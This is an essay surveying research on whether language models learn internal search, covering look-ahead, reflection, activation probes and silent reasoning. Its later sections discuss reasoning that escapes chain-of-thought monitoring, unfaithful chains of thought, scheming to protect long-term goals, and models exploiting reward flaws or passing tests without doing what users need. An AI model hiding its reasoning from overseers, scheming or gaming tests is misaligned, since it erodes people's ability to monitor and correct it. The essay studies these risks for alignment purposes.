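Chen, Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model would write look-ahead without using it. Attention may be bad at carrying a value from a distant leaf back to the first move across a long text. Models may have learned to respond to visible threats. Ignoring the deeper moves may also be sensible, because predictions of later positions get less reliable with every step. Finally, a model isn't penalized for look-ahead it doesn't use, whereas people find deep thinking tiring and tend to do it only when it helps.

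### Why larger trees still win more

However, the same study found that models that wrote larger trees won more games, including within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more games at the higher of two reasoning-effort settings. The weights were identical at both settings, so Chen, Li and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that search effort improves play. It is good evidence that more written reasoning helps, but weaker evidence about the tree in particular, because the setting changes the whole text, including how carefully the model reads the board.

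Breadth reconciles this with the myopic result. When the team predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, the number of first moves considered was a significant predictor and depth was not. A model that rates each first move quickly and plays the one it rates highest gains by rating more of them. This is much closer to best-of-N over moves than to tree search. For models that considered only a few moves, the choice was largely predictable from which moves were on the list, so these models made much of the decision when they proposed moves.

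All of this evidence comes from one game, four-in-a-row, and from models released in 2025, and the deletions cover only three of those models. Four-in-a-row also has no checkable answer at each turn, whereas a model doing mathematics can often test its result.

### Checks after the first answer

In mathematics, the written search often continues after the model has an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what that continuation achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

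Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a well-run search would do the reverse.

Models still get better when they train on texts full of reflection. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut successful chains at each of the first six candidate answers and had the original model finish each one. They then trained two models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on the results, using the same number of training tokens each time. Average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on chains cut at the sixth candidate than on chains cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.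 Kang and colleagues suspect that the longer texts help because they show several routes through the same problem.

Cutting the chains also produced a little evidence that the written text determines the final answer. When a chain stopped at a candidate answer, the model gave a different final answer less than 0.5% of the time.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what the late checks contain. They and an automatic labeller sorted 277,534 reasoning steps, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 kinds. After giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers through further checks, but all five had only formatting errors. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated earlier reasoning and added little.

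Better reflection was rare. In one chain, the model noticed that its coordinates gave a triangle an area of 81, although the problem stated that just part of it had an area of 288. It worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started again without them. To see whether models could do this more often, the researchers took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the text after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with examples, to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This produced correct answers in 43 of the 62 cases.

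That success rate overstates how well the method works, because the test included only answers known to be wrong. With a mixture of right and wrong answers, the same prompt might change some right answers to wrong ones, as review prompts did with GPT-4 in experiments by Huang and colleagues. The study also doesn't report how many of the 62 the models would have got right by simply trying again.

### Recovering from a mistake along the way

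In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found more benefit by counting differently. They compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six tests, three of them with images. GPT-4o read 15,282 answers and marked reasoning failures anywhere in the text, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step. Among answers with at least one failure, the recovery rate is the share that still end up correct.

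| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Visual puzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| Knowledge questions in 14 subjects | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Knowledge questions with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Logical arguments in short passages | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often on the first three tests, about equally often on the next two, and less than half as often on the last, where quickly recognising the form of an argument works better than a long derivation. GPT-4o's list of failures included the lucky guess, a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, so some of these "recoveries" did not repair the reasoning.

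Self-correction mattered mostly after a failure. Text-only answers in which the model corrected itself were 12 percentage points more likely to be right overall, and 39 points more likely among answers with a failure. Differences in problem difficulty could distort these comparisons, so the team also had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 problems eight times and compared answers to the same problem. Answers with a self-correction were right 27 points more often in the reasoning version of the model and 8 points more often in the ordinary version. This is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that corrections have no effect on the answer.

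### How the results fit together

Kang and colleagues count reflection only from the model's first complete answer onward. If a model drops an equation that leads nowhere and tries another before giving that answer, any benefit from the backtracking is credited to the "first try". Nyandwi and colleagues, by contrast, count a failure wherever it occurs.

The percentages are also calculated from different totals. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right with its first answer and then checks every answer twice. If the checks fix three of the 20 wrong answers, only 3 of the 200 checks, or 1.5%, corrected anything, and accuracy rises by three percentage points. Both numbers would fall well within Kang and colleagues' ranges, even though the checks fixed 15% of the wrong answers.

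In a family of Qwen models that take images, the advantage of answers containing a self-correction also shrank with model size, from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion. This is probably because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that it can notice, so it can check just as often but find fewer errors.

The model also needs some way to tell that an attempt has failed. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task without an easy test. Eight models had to invent trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which the two cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the tempting answer for the ball's price, 10 cents, is wrong. A question passed if it was clear, had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and did not copy a known puzzle. Only 59 of the first 256 questions (23%) passed. After the models wrote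 an analysis of each failure and tried again, the pass rate rose to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. The paper attributes most of the gain to chance, since drawing more samples and letting an outside judge pick the good ones would be expected to raise the pass rate. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

So a written search can change the answer when the model notices a failure while still working, but it seldom does once the model has written a complete answer. Neither finding shows whether the model lacks the information to do better.

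### An evaluator that the model underuses

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that a reasoning model's activations often contain information about whether its intermediate answers are correct. They split the chains of thought of six models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended with an intermediate answer, and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the final-layer activations at the end of the piece. In many cases the best probe was linear.

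The probe's pairwise accuracy ranged from roughly 0.7 on logic questions to over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. This is the measure used earlier for evaluators, except that here the two answers can come from different problems, so some of the score may reflect how easy a problem looks rather than whether the answer is right. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked on another, but transferred poorly from mathematics to logic. A probe on an ordinary Llama model did much worse than one on its reasoning counterpart, so training on long chains of thought may have strengthened the signal.

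Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models already act on this signal by stopping an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops by itself | 88.6% | – |
| Probe confidence above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe confidence above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. The model's activations therefore contained a usable evaluator, but the selection rule, here the decision to stop, did not make full use of it, because the model kept writing after its activations indicated that an answer was likely correct.

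In the small Countdown model that Lee and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, the evaluator controlled the search. One simple routine works well in Countdown, and that model had trained on nothing else, whereas the models Zhang and colleagues tested had mostly learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, including its extra checks. A network can evidently have an evaluator and still stop searching according to habits learned in training.

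### Answers without written steps

If a model's activations can hold an evaluation that never appears in its text, they may also hold other parts of its reasoning. The simplest way to measure this is to have the model answer without writing out any reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tested whether models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the results, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people. The network doesn't necessarily go through 40 minutes' worth of human steps,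 since it may recall a similar problem or use a method that no student would.

The ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come largely from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that it improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the geometric mean of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the models built on it can do without writing.

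Pretraining directly lowers perplexity, so a developer who only wants better text prediction also gets more reasoning that the model doesn't write out. This is partly unsurprising, because textbooks often print an answer without the steps that lead to it.

According to OpenAI, some architectural changes have the same effect. An ordinary transformer passes its activations through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before it has to write something. A chain of thought gets around this limit by storing intermediate results as text, while a looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token. GPT-6 Astra is built this way, according to a news report cited by draganover. Gai and colleagues' theorem on what a model can't do without a scaffold assumes a fixed depth, so extra loops would also loosen the limits it proves.

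Deleting a model's chain of thought should make little difference on a problem the model can easily solve without writing, because it may already have its answer when it starts to write. Deletion should hurt on problems beyond that ability, where the text has to hold results that the model can't compute in a single pass. This would help explain why removing the discussion of a four-in-a-row move often left the move unchanged, though nobody has measured how well those models play without any written reasoning. As models get better at solving problems without writing, they will need the text for a smaller share of ordinary problems.

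These measurements don't show how a model does the silent work. It could answer a 40-minute problem by silently searching over several approaches or by recognising the right one immediately. The small Countdown model in Qin and colleagues' experiments learned to look one step ahead silently, but nobody has shown anything comparable inside a model of GPT-6 Astra's size.

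## What this shows about how learned search could arise

Gradient descent improves a network by many small changes, but the parts of a search seem to help only when all are in place. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that the benefit of a new component depends on which others the network already has, so components that depend on few others tend to develop first. The work on language models suggests how training could still produce search.

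1. A proposer, a world model, an evaluator and a selection rule do little for a searcher one at a time, so training that starts from nothing gains nothing by building just one of them.
2. Text prediction builds rough versions of the first three anyway, because each one helps to predict text.
3. The missing part is then simple. A short program that kept the best candidates was enough to make GPT-4 far better at the Game of 24.
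4. Reward for correct answers can teach a model to do the selecting itself, in its own text.
5. A network can therefore reach search by changes that each pay off when they happen, without anyone programming the search.

### Why a little backtracking already pays

A small calculation shows what the second step contributes. Suppose a model's attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*. The model then judges the attempt, accepting a share *T* of right ones and a share *F* of wrong ones. When it rejects an attempt, it tries once more with probability *q*, and it keeps the second answer whatever it is. If the second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, then

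accuracy = *p* + *q* × *p*(1 − *p*)(*T* − *F*).

With *p* = 30%, *T* = 90% and *F* = 30%, a model that always retries after a rejection gets 42.6% right, and one that retries after a tenth of rejections gets 31.3%.

The gain in accuracy is the product of *q*, the tendency to go back, and *T* − *F*, the ability to tell right from wrong. If both are zero, a small increase in either one alone changes nothing, which is the difficulty Hubinger and colleagues raised. Pretraining makes *T* − *F* positive for reasons unrelated to search. After that, any increase in *q*, however small, raises accuracy in proportion.

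The calculation leaves out the extra computation that longer answers require. It also treats the second attempt as independent of the first, although Gu, De and colleagues found that later answers often repeat earlier ones. *T* − *F* can be close to zero, as it was for GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the model rejected nearly every correct answer.

### Whether reward finds the loop

Engineers wrote the search loop in Tree of Thoughts, so its success doesn't show that gradient descent would find one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero offers some evidence that it could, since the model came to backtrack far more often when trained with a reward for correct final answers. But its base model already reflected occasionally, so the reward may only have strengthened an existing behavior.

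Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that head start. Their agent explores a hidden tree in which every internal point has *k* branches and one leaf is the goal. At each step the agent can see whether it is at an internal point, a wrong leaf or the goal, and can go down a branch or back up. Repeating a move ends the episode, and the only reward is for reaching the goal. The agent is a tiny transformer whose weights all start at zero, and it has no examples to imitate.

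Training on trees one level deep, and then two levels deep, provably produces depth-first search. One attention head looks up which branches the agent has already tried at the current point and makes them less probable. Another makes the move up more probable after the agent reaches a wrong leaf. The trained agent also succeeds on trees deeper than any it saw in training.

The easy trees are essential to the proof. After training on one-level trees alone, the agent's success rate falls by roughly a factor of *k* with each extra level. Easy trees also supply reward more often. With three branches at each point, an agent that only goes down finds the goal one time in three on a one-level tree, but one time in 81 on a four-level tree. The proof in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds only with the right training data.

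Yang and colleagues also made the problem easier by design. They fixed what kind of information each head could look up, and in the second stage they froze all but one set of weights. Zero weights make every move equally likely, so from the start the agent sometimes sampled the move back up, and *q* in the formula above was never zero.

That matches the failures in larger models. Llama-3.2-3B rarely backtracked before training on Countdown, and it improved little from reward training until Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues showed it examples. In Sudoku experiments by Cai, Wang and colleagues, the runs without examples earned only the reward for formatting. Reward training seems able to produce the search loop when some sampled answers already backtrack and some problems are easy enough for a clumsy search to solve.

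### Searches in the training text

People write down their searches, in forum posts about failed attempts and in worked solutions that sometimes abandon one method for another. A language model could therefore have learned all four parts of the loop, including the selection rule, from predicting text, in which case reinforcement learning only made it run the loop more often. Word counts by Kou, Hou and colleagues are some evidence for this, because reinforcement learning rarely introduced "wait" to a model whose base version did not use it.

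A model trained to imitate searches still has to learn to search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model trained to predict written searches has to internalise all the components that produced them, including those the text leaves out. In Stream of Search, the text left out the estimate that guided each program's choices. Hubinger and colleagues made a broader argument in 2019 that because people often pursue goals, a system that predicts people may have to reason about optimization, and could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing.

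Models trained to imitate search can also do more than reproduce their training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer trained on suitably arranged records of depth-first search learns a procedure that works on graphs it has never seen. The Stream of Search model solved some puzzles that none of the programs it learned from had solved.

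Still, the objection narrows the argument. Nobody has cleanly shown reward producing backtracking in a language model that had never read any. Yang and colleagues' agent is a clean case, but it has only two attention heads and acts in a toy world. If copying is the main way models learn to search, the conclusion applies to systems trained on human text, and we can infer little from it about, for example, a robot trained only by reward. A model that copies search from human text may also copy some human standards for a good answer, which could be reassuring or not, depending on whose reasoning it copied.

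### Going back without comparing

Backtracking is narrower than search. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His example of a process that isn't search is a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a setting and reacts. A model that writes "wait" whenever some internal signal rises could be closer to a thermostat than to a chess program.

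The theorems don't settle how learned search could arise, because neither requires the network to learn an evaluator. In Yang and colleagues' trees, the environment labels the wrong leaves. In Wei and Kim's graph of dead ends, an outside checker stops the walker at the target. Both theorems prove that a network can learn a selection rule from reward when something outside it does the evaluating.

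Many standard searches don't rank candidates either. Depth-first search returns the first solution that passes a test, and a test is a score with two values. Lee, Sun and colleagues found such a test inside their Countdown model. The four-in-a-row models came closer to ranking, since a shallow rating of each first move often predicted which one they played.

Yang and colleagues also obtained a graded preference among branches by training an agent with reward. When the goal is more likely to be in some branches than others, and finding it later earns less, the best policy tries the most likely branches first. Their agent learned to do this, but with a fixed order of branches that applies at every point in the tree, so it never has to judge the particular state it is in.

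The best-supported account is therefore that today's models do a modest kind of search, in which they try something, quickly test or rate it, and move on. There is little evidence that they work out several whole plans and pick the highest-scoring one, and the four-in-a-row study found that models mostly did not use the look-ahead they had written.

### Search without text

A model that searches silently can't use written steps as memory. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* reports that a model that wrote out the route directly did about as well on small mazes as smaller models that wrote out a search first, but fell further behind them as the mazes grew.

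Depth helps more than this might suggest. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can silently check whether each branch leads to the target within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, because each added layer doubles the distance covered.

| Layers | Steps it can look ahead before each written move |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 129 |

This result describes what a model could do with suitable weights. The proof that training finds those weights covers only a two-layer model that writes out every point it visits.

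Other kinds of network provide better evidence that silent planning can arise. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a mechanistic account of how a recurrent network plans when it plays Sokoban, and cites earlier evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. A recurrent network carries its activations over from one step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour learned optimization because it gives the network more time to finish a computation.

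A chain of thought is another such memory, so written and silent search may be less separate than they look. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing verdicts on its attempts but still rejected the bad attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' small model learned to look one step ahead without writing. A model could first learn a search in text and then learn to do it silently, one piece at a time, saving tokens with each line it omits. In each of these two cases only a single piece became silent, and nobody has shown this happening to a whole search.

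### Cheap heuristics against search

Hubinger and colleagues' main reason to expect search is compression. A general method for finding paths takes less space to store than a list of every turn through a long maze, and it also solves other mazes. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour the method. They do not expect search for every task. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model does not need to search there, and a penalty on running time should push training towards rules of thumb worked out in advance.

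Vendrov thinks the compression argument fails for modern networks. Human programmers prefer short programs and often let them run slowly. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, which he puts at up to about 50 sequential steps, and any computation used for search can't be used for better heuristics. He makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

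The alignment researcher Rohin Shah similarly argues that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, and that developers will select very hard for efficiency. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans the proposer came up with.

His point is clearer in bits, the unit Hubinger and colleagues use for optimization, where one bit halves the set of options. A problem with 100 steps and ten options at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, so singling out one takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million complete plans supplies about 20 bits, and the proposer has to supply the other 312. A search that judges partial plans can do much better. Picking the right option at every step supplies all 332 bits with only 1,000 judgements, but it needs an evaluator that is right almost every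 time, and experiments by Chen, White and colleagues suggest such evaluators are rare.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that Shah's argument covers only guessing and checking. People planning a trip to the shops first find a free hour, which rules out most plans at once, and then choose a shop, rather than comparing thousands of whole trips. They can also produce heuristics on demand by dropping constraints. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any start and finish. This argument made Vendrov substantially more willing to expect searches that resemble A\*.

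Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, called Shah's position ironic after OpenAI released its o-series reasoning models, whose gains seemed to come from the wasteful trial and error that Shah expected to lose out. Shah stood by his position. He had long expected early powerful systems to be expensive to run, and he thinks getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could locate and swap for another. He seriously doubts that the first transformative AI systems will have such a goal, and is uncertain about later ones.

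Reasoning models weaken the argument from a fixed computation budget. A network with 50 sequential steps per token can take up to 500,000 steps over a chain of 10,000 tokens, so computation is much less scarce in a written search than Vendrov assumed. Reasoning models weaken Shah's narrower claim less, because the search in current models looks shallow and much of their skill lies in proposing good steps. Tree of Thoughts likewise improved far more with a stronger proposer than with a stronger evaluator.

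*Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* describes one route to inner optimization in which a model writes down plans and compares them. Current models will reliably list ten options, rate them and pick the best if a prompt asks for that. Some participants in the debate over hidden search expect this ability, as it improves, to cause the problems people associate with mesa-optimizers sooner than any search hidden in the layers.

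To meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, such a model must search internally and have an objective explicitly represented within the system. Text that a model writes and then reads is arguably inside the system, so its search may count as internal. If the prompt states the criterion, the objective comes from the user, and the original worry about an objective nobody chose hardly applies. That worry applies when the model supplies the criterion itself, as reasoning models do whenever they judge an attempt good enough.

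### Where the objective sits

| | Outside loop | Written search | Silent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the criterion | a scoring prompt or program | training, plus the user's request | training, plus the user's request |
| How people can inspect it | read the prompt or code | read the chain of thought, if it is faithful | study the activations |
| How people can change it | edit the prompt or code | change the request or retrain | change the request, retrain or edit activations |

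When a search loop runs outside the model, a programmer can read and replace the scoring prompt. If a language model does the scoring, the programmer's control is limited because the way the model interprets the prompt is also learned. For example, CodeLlama-13B's scores rose when a program came with added English text, though nothing in the prompt made that a criterion. AlphaEvolve's criterion is code, so a programmer can inspect the whole standard, including any mistakes in it.

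In a written search, the model judges attempts by whatever standard earned reward for final answers in training, because nobody writes the standard for it. Quite different standards can do equally well in training, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example. For example, if a programming model is rewarded for passing tests, one version might look for code that does what the user needs and another for code that passes the tests it expects. Both would earn the same reward as long as the tests are good.

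The chain of thought might reveal which standard a model is using, but only if it is faithful. Pavel Izmailov, an NYU professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, put the chances that current training methods encourage faithful chains at "not very high", according to NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. *o1 is a bad idea* explains that training rewards any pattern in the text that leads to better answers, whether it is sound reasoning or a subtle way for the model to prompt itself, so over time the words could stop meaning what they appear to mean. Qwen's missing verdicts on Countdown are a mild example, since readers could still see which attempts it dropped but no longer why.

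*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* offers some reassuring evidence. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 can reason towards goals over many steps, know a great deal about how AI training works, and sometimes exploit flaws in their rewards. Yet in ordinary training environments, their chains of thought show no traces of scheming, meaning plans to perform well in training in order to protect long-term goals. This is true even of R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on its chains of thought to look harmless. The strength of this evidence depends on how faithfully the chains of thought reflect the models' reasoning. The evidence also concerns only scheming, so a model could show no sign of it and still have a standard that differs in some less alarming way from the one its developers wanted.

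In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes dealing with a learned objective directly by locating the search inside a network, locating the network's own concept of what people want, and making that concept the search's target. When the search runs in an outside loop, this amounts to editing one line. Changing the request to a chatbot already redirects most of its work, and Shah agrees that systems of the near future will be easy to redirect in this way. But a new request changes the task and may not change the learned standard for when an attempt is good enough. Lee, Sun and colleagues came closer to changing that standard when they flipped their Countdown model's verdicts by adding a vector to its activations. This worked because the model applied one simple test in a rigid routine.

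Hubinger and colleagues also considered building the search into the system by hand, so that the network would gain less from learning its own. Designers could then specify or train the objective directly, though a learned objective could still go wrong in situations unlike the training data. A scaffold could reduce the benefit of learned search only if the model trained inside it, because a loop added after training doesn't change what training rewarded. DeepSeek tried tree search in training and abandoned it, so R1-Zero had to produce whole answers by itself and gained from any selection it could do in its own text.
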